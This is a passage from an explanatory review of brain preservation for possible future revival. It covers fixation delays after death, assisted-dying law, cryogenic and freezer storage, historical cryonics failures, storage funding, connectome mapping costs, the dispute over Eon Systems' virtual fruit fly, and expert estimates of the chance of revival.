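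The random choice of slices is the best feature of this test, because it prevented Song from showing only her best tissue. But Critch saw only one rat, with a five-minute delay, so he learned that the method can work after death but very little about how long the delay can be. Song's published images from the demonstration also show only single thin sections. Tracing a fibre from one cell to another requires a stack of sections, which she did provide for the pigs.

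### Human brains after longer delays

Song once thought that preservation might be able to start as late as two hours after death. That would have been long enough to work with hospices and wait for patients to die naturally. She changed her mind after seeing electron microscope images of animal and human brains.

The best of the human brains came from a 46-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) who had an assisted death and donated his body to research. Song began perfusing his brain about 90 minutes after he died. Some regions did not perfuse at all. Even in a region that did, fluid had collected around a capillary, and the mesh of fine fibres between the cells looked indistinct. Song calls it the best-preserved whole human brain she has ever seen, but says the damage scares her. Ken Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation reviewed the images and thought the tissue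 was not traceable.

Garrood and colleagues studied much longer delays, often of more than a day. They perfused the brains of 77 body donors with a formaldehyde solution, usually adding a dye and a contrast agent to show where it went. They graded each region from 0 to 3, where 2 meant the solution had reached 50% to 95% of it. Based on the brain's surface, average grades ranged from 1.94 in the area supplied by the front arteries to 1.29 in the cerebellum, at the back.

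Perfusion was patchy in almost every brain. In the 11 brains the group examined under a light microscope, large vessels were often clear while the capillaries next to them were still full of blood cells. A brain that looks well perfused from outside may therefore contain a lot of tissue that received little or no fluid. In 14 of 66 cases, perfusion pushed tissue down into the spinal canal, a sign that part of the brain had swollen. Five of the researchers, including McKenzie, work for a non-profit that preserves brains, and they deserve credit for publishing such mixed results.

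Quality tended to fall as the delay grew, but the correlation between delay and the surface grades was only −0.45, so delay accounted for about a fifth of the variation in those grades. Garrood and colleagues graded one donor's brain 2 in every region by eye, by CT scan and under the microscope, despite a delay of 36.5 hours. They suspect that the manner of death explains much of the remaining variation, but they often knew too little about the donors' last days to check.

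None of this contradicts Song, where the goal is to preserve every synapse. A pump can push fluid through much of a brain a day and a half after death, but a brain graded 2 throughout may have received no fixative in a third of its tissue.

Immersion after a long delay has also given mixed results. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of a woman with ALS who chose assisted suicide in Germany. Alexander German, whose group vitrified the mouse brains, was involved in her care. A pathology team removed her brain 20 hours after death, kept it in fixative for two weeks, and then took a core less than a millimetre wide from the back of it. Synapses and their vesicles were still recognisable, but holes had opened throughout the mesh of fibres. The fixative took longer to reach deeper tissue, which may well be in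 worse condition.

The most detailed evidence comes from Garrood and colleagues' companion study of nine people and a dog, whose brains were preserved 1.5 to 96 hours after death. The group took electron microscope images of the cortex and of the thalamus, which lies deep in the brain. Many images contained pale areas with no clear membranes, which could be fluid, debris or structures too faint to see. The group graded none of the images from the dog, preserved after 1.5 hours, as damaged in this way. Two people, one preserved after 4.25 hours and the other after 72, had no cortex images graded as damaged, but all their thalamus images were. A man preserved after only 2.5 hours had damage in both regions.

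Garrood and colleagues found no significant relationship between delay and this kind of damage. Ten brains are too few to conclude that delay is harmless, especially as the donors died in such different ways. Still, one of the better results came from a man whose brain was preserved only by immersion in fixative, after a 96-hour delay. Only three of his ten images showed the damage.

They also traced synapses through stacks of sections from three samples of cortex, and could follow each one until it or the stack ended. In two of the samples, from the dog and the person preserved after 4.25 hours, they could follow some of the attached fibres as well. Hayworth's verdict on the 90-minute brain was less favourable, but this was a much easier test. Each stack had ten sections, each 80 nanometres thick, so it was less than a thousandth of a millimetre deep. A fibre that was clear over that distance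 could become impossible to follow just beyond it.

### Whether untraceable tissue has lost the information

Song argues that without evidence to the contrary, we should assume a brain is untraceable, because there are many more ways for it to become untraceable than to stay traceable. McKenzie and his co-authors, however, suspect that some of the structure that appears to be missing is still present but can't be seen with current methods.

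Osmium, a standard stain in electron microscopy, binds mainly to fats in cell membranes, which start to break down quickly after death. Proteins may last longer. When Garrood and colleagues used antibodies to stain the protein skeleton inside nerve fibres, they saw continuous axons even in brains preserved more than 60 hours after death, including some that looked to be in poor condition under the electron microscope.

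This is a good argument for trying other stains, but it doesn't show that the connectome is still there. The antibody images come from a light microscope, which can show a fibre for some distance but not whether its thinnest branches still reach their synapses. The two sets of samples also came from opposite halves of each brain, which may not have been equally well preserved. Garrood and colleagues doubt that software could easily correct for the pale areas, which they describe as "haphazard, and enigmatic".

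A convincing test would need a known answer. Researchers could record which cells connect to which in a piece of an animal's brain, leave the brain for several hours after death, and ask analysts who had not seen the record to work out the connections from the decayed tissue. If they succeeded, Song would be turning people away for no good reason. Until someone passes such a test, her rule is the safer guide for anyone who can choose when to be preserved. It is less useful for someone who has already been dead for six hours, because without preservation they are certain to be lost.

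### Why preservation waits for legal death

Nectome could avoid almost all of this damage by replacing a living patient's blood with fixative, as Song did with the prize-winning pig. But this would kill the patient, and the law does not allow it even if the patient is terminally ill and consents. In Nectome's process, the patient has to take the medication themselves, and the team can begin only after the patient is declared dead. Many doctors might accept an earlier start. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, 44.3% of the US physicians surveyed supported beginning before cardiac arrest in assisted dying, and 28.8% opposed it.

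A limit of 12 minutes after death requires a planned death. An ambulance crew might need that long to arrive. A hospice cannot predict the hour of a patient's death, and even if a team waited at the bedside for a week, slow dying might already have damaged the blood vessels. With assisted dying, the patient picks the day, the surgeons wait nearby, and the team can arrange for a blood thinner in advance. Nectome therefore offers no emergency service. Its method is unavailable to people who die suddenly, and to anyone who cannot lawfully have an assisted death or does not want one.

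Even a planned death, the kind that best suits preservation, can involve a long wait. German law treats assisted suicide as a non-natural death, which must be reported to the police and the public prosecutor. They either release the body or order a forensic autopsy, which would delay preservation and physically disrupt the brain.

The woman in German and colleagues' report was in her early fifties and had planned carefully, asking to donate her organs as well as have her brain preserved. She died at home, an independent doctor recorded a non-natural death, and the police and prosecutor gave a preliminary release. The pathology department cooled her body to 0 °C within six hours, but the autopsy took place only the next morning. The same team received the brains of two other patients more than 24 hours after death, because of delays caused by an undertaker in one case and the prosecutor in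 the other. The team could see the decay in both brains with the naked eye.

She could not donate her vital organs either. German law requires doctors to establish irreversible loss of brain function before organ donation. If the donor's heart has stopped, the rules make them wait at least three hours before they can do this, and most organs do not last that long. Most countries that allow donation after the heart stops require only a short wait, enough to rule out the heart restarting by itself.

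German and colleagues propose a hospital unit where a patient with independent approval for assisted dying would die under legal oversight, with forensic documentation done on the spot. Staff would then move the body to an operating theatre, where surgeons could remove organs for transplant and another team could perfuse the brain. The plan would be compatible with a short wait after the heart stops, but Germany would have to change its law. German and colleagues also discuss a more radical version, in which the patient would make themselves unconscious and the preservation procedure would then end their life. That would eliminate the delay, but in Germany it would probably count as killing on request, which is a crime.

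## Storage for decades or centuries

A preserved brain has to stay unchanged until someone can revive the person, and it is mainly cold that keeps it unchanged. Molecules react when they collide with enough energy, called the activation energy, and fewer of them have that much in colder tissue. As a rule of thumb, reaction rates halve with each 10 °C drop. The Aggie Transcript's *Human Cryopreservation* calculates that the reaction rate of the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase falls by almost exactly half between 40 °C and 30 °C.

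Song and Dever apply the rule 22 times, once for each 10 °C between room temperature and liquid nitrogen, to estimate that one second's worth of chemical change at room temperature takes 48 days in liquid nitrogen. On that estimate, a brain stored in liquid nitrogen for a century changes about as much as it would in 13 minutes at room temperature.

The rule works best near ordinary temperatures. It approximates the Arrhenius equation, k = A·e^(−E/RT), in which k is the reaction rate, E the activation energy, T the temperature above absolute zero and R a constant. A reflects how often molecules meet in a position to react. Because T is in the denominator, each further drop of 10 °C slows a reaction by a larger factor than the last. *How Cold Is Cold Enough?* (Hixon, 1985) applies the equation to catalase, a very fast enzyme. Cooling catalase from 20 °C to 0 °C slows it by a factor of about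 2.4, and cooling it from −180 °C to −200 °C by a factor of about 31,000. In liquid nitrogen, catalase would take about 25 million years to do what it does in one second at body temperature.

That figure depends heavily on the activation energy. *How cold is really cold enough?*, a blog post by ciphergoth (2011), includes the same calculation for other values. At 50 kilojoules per mole, liquid nitrogen slows a reaction by a factor of more than 10²⁵, but at 5 kilojoules per mole the factor is only 340. At the lower value, a century of storage would allow as much change as three and a half months at body temperature, which would ruin a brain.

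Molecules in vitrified tissue can barely move to react, which is the stronger reason for confidence. The simple calculation leaves out this effect because it treats A as constant. In *Systems for Intermediate Temperature Storage for Fracture Reduction and Avoidance* (2011), the biophysicist Brian Wowk writes that chemical change in the glass is probably negligible over anything shorter than geological time.

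### Liquid nitrogen and cracking

Liquid nitrogen stays at −196 °C without electricity for as long as any liquid remains. *Long-Term Patient Care and Maintenance* (de Wolf and Platt, 2019) reports that Alcor's standard steel tank holds enough to keep its patients submerged for at least 30 days. Alcor stores people head down so that the head would be the last part to warm. A vacuum between the tank's walls insulates it, and if the vacuum fails, the nitrogen boils off quickly. The Cryonics Institute, a provider in Michigan, packs the walls of its tanks with volcanic glass, which still insulates reasonably well without a vacuum.

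Dry ice is easier to buy but too warm for long-term storage. Hixon calculated that a century at −79 °C, the temperature of dry ice, would do about as much damage as 40 days at body temperature. Vitrified tissue is also still liquid at −79 °C, so ice could form in it.

The main weakness of liquid nitrogen storage is that tissue cracks as it cools to −196 °C. Glass made from cryoprotectant breaks under about 3% of the stress that window glass can bear. In 1983, Alcor examined the bodies of three people who had come from another facility and found fractures in most of their organs. One person's spinal cord had snapped every 6 cm along the 20 cm examined. Alcor later began placing microphones against patients' brains during cooling, and the microphones have picked up apparent cracking in every patient cooled to −196 °C. Some of these sounds may not come from cracks, since Wowk has heard similar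 ones from samples that turned out to be intact.

Cracks may not destroy much information. Wowk expects the broken faces to be smooth and to stay almost in contact while the tissue is solid, so a future technology could match them up. That is plausible, but he notes that nobody has specifically studied the fracture faces of vitrified tissue. Cracks rule out reviving a brain just by warming it and restoring its blood flow, so they remove the main advantage of preserving it without chemical fixation.

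Storing tissue at around −140 °C should reduce cracking. Alcor has a tank for this, developed by Wowk's company. An insulated chamber sits above a pool of liquid nitrogen, and a small heater keeps the chamber at the right temperature. If the power fails, the chamber gets colder, which is safer than getting warmer. But the pool lasts only about five days at −140 °C, and storage costs at least three times as much as immersion in liquid nitrogen. The tank also didn't eliminate cracking, which microphones still detected even when technicians spent months cooling a patient.

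Warmer storage also increases the risk of ice forming during rewarming, because the seeds that ice grows from form fastest near the glass transition temperature. Storage well below that temperature suppresses the seeds but makes some cracking almost certain. De Wolf and Platt concluded that no known storage temperature reliably avoids both problems.

### Fixed tissue at −32 °C

Fixed tissue does not have to become a glass, because its proteins are already bound in place. Nectome plans to store people at −32 °C, with enough cryoprotectant to prevent ice. Harms (2026), in *Nectome*, points out that ordinary industrial freezers can do this, which avoids nitrogen deliveries and cracking. Harms is an AI safety researcher who visited the company and bought two preservations, so he has a stake in its success, but these advantages follow from the physics. Neuroscientists already store thin fixed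 slices in a similar way. *Long-term storage of chemically fixed vibratome-sectioned brain tissue* (2022), from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a laboratory protocol that uses antifreeze at −20 °C.

Fixed tissue can also survive a freezer failure. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* reports well-preserved fine structure after freezer storage and predicts that the structure would last even if the brain warmed up, whereas an unfixed brain would start to rot. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* page describes an even simpler arrangement, with fixed brains kept in preservative fluid in a refrigerator. The non-profit will use liquid nitrogen on request, but considers it slightly worse because of the cracking.

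None of these methods stops chemical change. By the halving rule, reactions at −32 °C run about 37 times slower than at 20 °C, so a century in the freezer is equivalent to nearly three years at room temperature. That might be too long, because fixation does not bind everything. *A case for developing aldehyde stabilized cryopreservation* describes a fixed brain as stable for months, after which unbound molecules, such as the fats in cell membranes, slowly drift out of place.

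Brain banks have stored fixed tissue in fluid for decades, but a review by McKenzie (2024) found that the long-term effects on neural circuits are poorly understood. Song, commenting as aurelia, thinks a person preserved by Nectome would probably remain stable at room temperature for years or even decades. She says the company's ageing experiments so far support stability for more than a month.

### What twelve hours at 60 °C can show

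In one of those experiments, the rat demonstration that Andrew Critch watched, the half of the brain left in the oven for about twelve hours looked almost as good as the half kept at −32 °C.

Heat speeds up slow reactions, so a short time in an oven can simulate long storage. Under the halving rule, in which reaction rates halve with each 10 °C drop, reactions run 16 times faster at 60 °C than at 20 °C. The test's twelve hours in the oven were therefore equivalent to eight days at room temperature, which supports Song's estimate of at least a week. By the same rule, the test was equivalent to about ten months at −32 °C. Simulating a century at that temperature would take about two months in the oven, which Nectome could easily try.

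Even a two-month test would depend on the activation energy. For a process with a barrier of 20 kilojoules per mole, less than half what the halving rule implies, twelve hours at 60 °C would be equivalent to only eight days in the freezer. Some of the slow drift of unbound molecules might have a barrier this low. The microscope images show membranes and synapses but cannot distinguish individual proteins, so they could miss molecular losses. An oven test also cannot detect problems caused by cold, such as ice that takes years to form.

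The test is good evidence that a fixed brain can survive a funeral, a journey or a freezer failure, but it provides little evidence about whether the brain would still be preserved in 2126.

### The people who thawed

Every method needs an organisation to keep paying for nitrogen or electricity, and the first such organisations failed almost completely. Perry (1992), who works for Alcor and updated his account in 2014, documented 17 people frozen up to the end of 1973. Only James Bedford is still frozen, because his relatives took him away almost immediately. His son kept him in several places before handing him over to Alcor. A 1991 examination found that he was still frozen and had not visibly deteriorated, according to Inside Science.

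The most notorious losses happened in an underground vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles. Robert Nelson, a television repairman, ran the Cryonics Society of California. In 1969 he and a mortician cut open a capsule that held one person, packed three more inside and had it welded shut. The capsule went into the vault the next year. Nelson later told a court that relatives had stopped paying and that he had maintained the capsule for another year and a half. Perry infers that he then quietly let all four people thaw.

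A second capsule held three people, including an eight-year-old girl. Its insulation failed, and when this was noticed in about 1974, the capsule had long been without nitrogen. Nelson testified that he went on maintaining it for several years. In 1979 he stopped trying to preserve the last two people in the vault, a man and a six-year-old boy, which brought the total lost to nine. Families sued, and the court found Nelson liable for fraud and awarded damages of nearly a million dollars. The mortician's insurer paid $400,000, and Nelson paid only his own legal fees.

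Storage has also failed for reasons other than lack of money. Nicholas DeBlasio, a policeman, kept the frozen bodies of his wife and another woman in a vault in New Jersey. Their capsule had no gauge for temperature or nitrogen, and its lid kept icing over. In 1978 someone broke the ice with a heavy tool and made the capsule's vacuum leak. DeBlasio had it repaired, but it failed again, and he buried both women in 1980 after they had thawed twice. Mike Darwin, who helped to remove the bodies, blamed the loss on "lack of sense" rather than lack of money.

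A court can also order a well-run provider to give up someone it has stored. Alcor froze a woman in 1990 at her husband's request, but she turned out to have written in her will that she did not want this. Her husband fought for years to keep her there and lost, and Alcor had to release her for burial in 1994. When staff examined her brain, they found it had cracked into five large pieces.

### Funding and governance since then

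Perry points out that the relatives who stopped paying had usually made no plans to be preserved themselves. He would put storage in the hands of people who have signed up for preservation, because they have a personal reason to keep the tanks full.

Alcor takes payment in advance and puts part of each person's fee into a separate Patient Care Trust, whose investment returns pay for storage. *The Allocation of Long Term Care Costs at Alcor* (Merkle, 2012) reports that in 2011 the trust held about $7 million and spent about $170,000 on 107 patients. This was 2.4% of its assets, slightly above the target of 2%. If investments earn 7% a year after inflation, a trust that spends 2% grows by 5% a year and more than doubles in 20 years. If it spends 4%, a few bad years in the stock market could push spending above returns, and the trust might eventually run out of money. The trust does not pay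 for publicity or for lawsuits over newly arrived patients, so a family dispute should not use up money meant for everyone else.

Merkle, an Alcor board member, bases the 7% on the long-run record of American shares. A cautious fund would hold safer assets too and earn less. If it made only 3%, spending at the 2011 rate would leave almost no growth, and the trust is also supposed to pay for revival one day.

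Nectome plans to set aside 100 times the yearly cost of storage for each person, so it needs to spend only 1% a year. Harms guesses this will come to about $30,000. A separate non-profit modelled on Alcor's arrangement would hold the bodies and the money, so they could outlast the company. In March 2026, Song said the non-profit did not exist yet and there was no endowment because Nectome had not preserved anyone. If both organisations failed and the money was gone, clients would be buried in permafrost or cremated, depending on what each had chosen.

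### The chance of lasting until revival

A stored person could be lost through bankruptcy, accident, war or a court order. If the combined risk is the same each year, r, the chance of lasting t years is (1 − r)^t.

| Yearly risk of loss | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |

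When the yearly risk of loss is small, the chance of staying preserved depends almost entirely on that risk multiplied by the number of years. Someone who faces a 2% yearly risk for a century has a 13% chance of staying preserved. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.5% raises that chance to 61%, and cutting the wait to 25 years instead raises it to 60%. The expected date of revival therefore matters as much as the quality of the storage.

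Nobody knows which row of the table applies. Alcor has lasted since 1972, but an organisation with a 2% yearly risk of collapse would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving those 54 years, and one with a 0.5% risk would have about a three-in-four chance. Alcor's survival therefore only modestly favours the lower figure. A provider that collapses could also lose everyone in its care at once, so a 61% chance of survival may mean a 61% chance that nearly everyone lasts and a 39% chance that nobody does.

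The length of the wait is just as uncertain. In 1985, Hixon thought revival was very likely to take 40 to 50 years, and 41 years have passed since then. Song doubts that her clients will need a full century of storage. Advanced AI could make the wait much shorter, but if it also brought war or economic collapse, the yearly risk to stored brains would rise when revival was close.

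## What revival would require

A stored brain has the damage that killed the person and whatever damage preservation added. Future doctors might repair the original tissue and make it work again, or they might scan the brain and run a whole brain emulation from the scan. The most developed scanning methods require cutting the brain into thin slices. People disagree about whether an emulation would be the same person as the one preserved. For those who think it would not, only biological repair would count as revival.

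Song, posting as aurelia, writes that Nectome's clients can restrict destructive scanning, allow it only after 100 years if nothing else works, or ask to wait until 1,000 other people have tried it and liked the result.

### Repairing the original tissue

To revive someone whose brain was vitrified without fixation, doctors would first have to rewarm the whole brain and wash out the cryoprotectant safely, both of which are unsolved problems. They would also have to repair the damage from the hours around death and cure whatever killed the patient. If the patient was old, they would probably have to reverse some ageing too, or the patient would soon die of something else.

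People already in storage need more than this, because their brains are no longer viable and would decay if warmed. Most of the repair would probably have to be done while the tissue was cold, since warm cells need oxygen within minutes and damaged blood vessels could not deliver it. This is why Ralph Merkle's plans for reviving Alcor's patients depend on microscopic repair machines that do not yet exist.

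A fixed brain would be even harder to revive. A repair process would have to undo the chemical links that fixation forms between proteins, or replace the molecules. Pathologists can partly reverse formaldehyde's links by heating a thin slice of tissue, which lets antibodies reach the proteins, but the cells stay dead. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie point out in *What are memories made of?* that fixation also lets the differences in ion concentration across cell membranes run down. Neurons need those differences to fire, so the repair process would have to restore them in some 86 billion cells.

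Fixation therefore suits emulation better, and laboratories that map brains already fix the tissue. Vitrification without fixation suits biological repair, provided that someone learns to keep the brain viable. It suits emulation less well at present because the tissue shrinks and is hard to trace.

### Making the map

Emulation starts with a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the connections between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to make one. Technicians cut the fixed brain into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces every neuron from one section to the next. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two together, so people check and correct its work. This proofreading has been the largest expense in mapping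 mammal brains.

The first connectome, of a roundworm with 300 neurons, took 15 years and appeared in 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. The map took 33 person-years to proofread. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons, followed in September 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date.

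| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | Images at 10 nm resolution | What researchers have mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | 0.002–0.006 (whole body) | 4–12 terabytes | Whole nervous system, several individuals |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 | 80 terabytes | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | 1 mm³ of cortex, mostly not proofread |
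| Human | 86 billion | 1.2 million | 2.4 zettabytes (2,400 exabytes) | 1 mm³ of cortex, mostly not proofread |

The mouse sample comes from the visual cortex and contains about 120,000 neurons. The MICrONS consortium, which produced it, recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons before the mouse died, so researchers can compare the wiring with what the cells did. Software found 523 million synapses in the sample, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

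Two American projects are each trying to map 10 cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain. A Harvard-led group plans to map part of the hippocampus for $33 million, and seems to be continuing despite trouble with its federal funding in 2025. The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, is using two electron microscopes with 91 beams each and expects to need five years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes, and that proofreading it could cost more than $1 billion.

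These costs are falling. In 2025 an AI system called PATHFINDER let people proofread 84 times as much on high-quality images. If it did as well on a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost about $12 million instead of $1 billion. Imaging would then probably be the main expense, so cheaper access to microscopes would matter more. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome, now wants to spread high-speed imaging across biology.

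### The size of a human brain

In 2024 a team published images of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, removed during epilepsy surgery. They took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at that resolution it would produce

1.4 petabytes × 1,200,000 ≈ 1.7 million petabytes, or 1.7 zettabytes.

That is about a tenth of one estimate of the world's total digital storage in 2025. But storage is probably the easiest problem to solve. Existing software can compress such images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, which would leave about 13 exabytes, enough to fill a few very large data centres.

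Imaging is a much bigger obstacle. At the speeds Zanichelli and colleagues cite, imaging one brain would take about 30,000 electron microscopes a decade. Proofreading would also be very expensive. Correcting the nearby branches of one difficult mouse neuron takes about 40 hours and costs about $400. At that price, proofreading the 16 billion neurons of a human cortex would cost $6.4 trillion. An 84-fold improvement would reduce this to about $76 billion, still far too much for one patient. Human neurons may also cost more to trace, and the cerebellum would add 69 billion neurons, though most of these are small.

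Expansion microscopy could be cheaper than electron microscopy. Technicians embed fixed tissue in a gel and swell it until an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses. They can also label particular proteins, most of which an electron microscope cannot identify. In 2025 one group used this method to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that rate, imaging a human brain in a decade would take about 90,000 microscopes, but these are relatively cheap and faster ones exist.

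The research organisation E11 Bio has another way to avoid proofreading. It uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of marker proteins, so that software can match up the fragments of a cell by their markers. Only living neurons can make the proteins, so a patient would need the treatment before death, and the method would do little for people already in storage.

### Giving the map working properties

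A connectome shows which neurons connect, but a model of the brain must also include the strength of each synapse and how readily each neuron fires. With a living animal, researchers can record the brain's activity and adjust the model until it matches. They cannot do this with a preserved brain, so they would have to infer these properties from its structure and from general knowledge of human neurons.

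Neuroscientists think the missing recordings would make emulation more likely to succeed. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked them how likely it was that an emulation could, in theory, reproduce an individual's long-term memory behaviour. The median answer was 40% given an ideally preserved brain and recordings from other members of the species, and 62% with recordings from the same individual.

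Researchers can already infer some functional properties of a brain from its structure. In mouse cortex, for example, larger synapses are reliably stronger. But a wiring diagram can leave out a lot. In the roundworm, researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Forty years after researchers published the worm's wiring diagram, models can reproduce its zigzag crawl and some other behaviour, but nobody has faithfully emulated the whole animal.

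The fruit fly gives more reason for optimism. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire connectome into a working model with very simple neurons, which add up their inputs, gradually lose charge, and fire when they reach a threshold. They tuned only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and applied it to the whole brain. They compared the model with 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming, and it was right 91% of the time.

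Shiu's model of the fly brain is crude, but its success with feeding and grooming suggests that wiring alone determines a lot of behaviour. Those behaviours are much the same in every fly, though. To revive a person, an emulation would also have to reproduce what that individual had learned, which Shiu's model was not built to do.

### The dispute over an "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, then eats, while a model of its brain flickers beside it. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with 91% behaviour accuracy. This figure seems to come from Shiu's tests of the brain model without a body, so it does not measure how closely the virtual fly's behaviour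 matches a real fly's.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more careful account. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, software activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's model. After the model runs for 15 milliseconds, the software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". A separate body model, built by other researchers, carries them out with controllers trained to imitate real flies. Eon chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. It also concedes that the visual activity in the video is "decorative", with little effect on what the fly does, and that the model largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones.

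Eon's fly brain model does not compute leg movements. In a living fly, thousands of neurons in the nerve cord do that, and the model includes none of them. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a few lines of code could replace the connectome (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk), and the video would look much the same.

In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made a similar point by connecting a simulated roundworm connectome to a virtual fly's body and training an extra network to translate between them. The fly walked, but the trained network could have produced much of the walking itself, whereas Eon says it set its system's links by hand. Even with that difference, the experiment shows that lifelike walking is very weak evidence of a faithful brain model. Eon could answer the criticism by showing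 that its fly stops behaving normally when the brain model's connections are shuffled at random. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, wants a stricter test that compares activity inside the model with activity in real flies.

Even people close to Eon disagree about the word "upload". Aurelia Song, a co-founder who still advises the company, calls its fly a "partial upload". Kenneth Hayworth, another adviser, says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he urged Eon not to announce an upload without very good evidence. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu said that it was not a full copy of a real fly and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

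The critics are right about the word, because Eon did not show that anything particular to one fly had survived. It joined a brain model to a body, which is useful engineering. A better test for brain preservation would be to teach a fly to avoid a smell, preserve and scan its brain, and see whether the emulation avoids the smell too. The 2026 map of the male fly should help connect an emulation to a body, since it includes the nerve cord.

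Eon also plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That looks very unlikely if the company means a model built from a complete connectome. By the 2025 estimate, finishing the imaging alone in that time would take more than 100 of the Allen Institute's microscopes.

### Running the model

Computers can already run crude models with as many neurons as a human brain. A Chinese-led team simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But the team estimated the connections from brain scans made up of 3-millimetre cubes, so the model was not a copy of anyone's brain.

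Nobody knows how much computing power a faithful emulation would need, because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put the requirement between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second. Hardware that meets the lowest estimate has existed for years, but no foreseeable computer could meet the highest.

Leaving details out of an emulation could also change the person's life after revival. The simpler human-scale designs in Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates omit long-term changes in synapses, so an emulated person could remember their childhood but not form a lasting memory of waking up. The person would also need a body, real or simulated. A generic body might be enough, since people who lose limbs keep their identity and memories, but the revived person might have to relearn how to walk.

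### What advanced AI could add

AI is already making tracing cheaper, and a much more capable system might remove most of the human work. It could also help with biological repair by designing less toxic cryoprotectants, ways to undo chemical links, or the repair machines Merkle describes. It would still have to test these designs on real tissue, and someone would have to build the microscopes. AI could speed up this work a great deal, but faster thinking alone would not reduce the time a microscope needs to image each slice of brain.

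AI could also infer some of the structure that is missing from a damaged brain. Suppose a short stretch of a nerve fibre has dissolved and only one fibre on the far side of the gap has the right width, direction and proteins. A system trained on thousands of healthy brains could infer with confidence that the two were connected. It could similarly estimate the strength of a synapse from its size and the molecules that remain.

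Damaged brain structure can be inferred only if the surviving evidence favours one answer. If a cluster of synapses has dissolved, and a thousand different arrangements would have left the same debris, the tissue no longer shows which arrangement the person had, and greater intelligence cannot recover that information from it. Letters, photographs and friends' memories might rule out some possibilities, but they record very little of what a brain contains.

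An AI used to repair a preserved brain might invent what is missing. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up a plausible answer. Similarly, a system that rebuilt lost brain tissue from typical human examples could give a revived person false memories, which the person might feel certain were real. Using typical tissue would be less of a problem in circuits that are alike in everyone, such as those that control breathing.

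Advanced AI helps most when the brain has been preserved well and the remaining problems are cost and engineering. It might also make revival possible for some brains that now seem beyond recovery, though Song doubts that a brain damaged by traditional cryonics retains enough information for even a superintelligence to revive the person.

### Who would do it

Even if a method of revival worked, people would have to decide to use it. The first patients would face a serious risk, because cutting up a brain to scan it destroys the original, and a failed scan might make a second attempt impossible. Society would also have to be rich and stable enough to spend resources on strangers. If the median date for human emulation in Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey of neuroscientists, around 2125, is roughly right, almost everyone who knew today's patients will have died by then. A storage organisation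 with money and a duty to its patients could act for them. It would be much more likely to succeed if revival cost about as much as a surgical operation than if it cost $76 billion.

Whoever revives a preserved person might also mistreat them. Andregg advertises that an uploaded person would be "editable", which is appealing only if that person decides on the edits. Unless the law protected emulations, whoever held the file could copy, alter or run it against the person's will. Nectome asks clients what it should do if it is about to lose custody of their bodies, for instance after a major change of government. They can choose cremation, or stay preserved and accept that someone else will decide what happens to them.

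## Estimates of the chance of revival

Nobody has yet revived a preserved person, so preservation has no measured success rate. In *Will Cryonics Work?*, Ralph Merkle describes an experiment that would measure it by preserving one group of people, leaving a control group unpreserved, and counting the survivors in each a century later. People dying now have to rely on estimates, which come from surveys of experts or from multiplying the chances of the separate steps needed for revival. These estimates range from well over 50% to less than 1 in 1,000, partly because they estimate different things.

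### What neuroscientists expect a preserved brain to retain

From August to October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists about the physical basis of memory. They emailed 305 people, mostly researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories in the brain, and offered them $75 each. They also emailed 4,125 people listed in the abstracts of COSYNE, a computational and systems neuroscience conference, and offered them $20 each. Only 12% of the first group and 7% of the second replied. But the invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory, so people with strong views on brain preservation had no special reason to respond.

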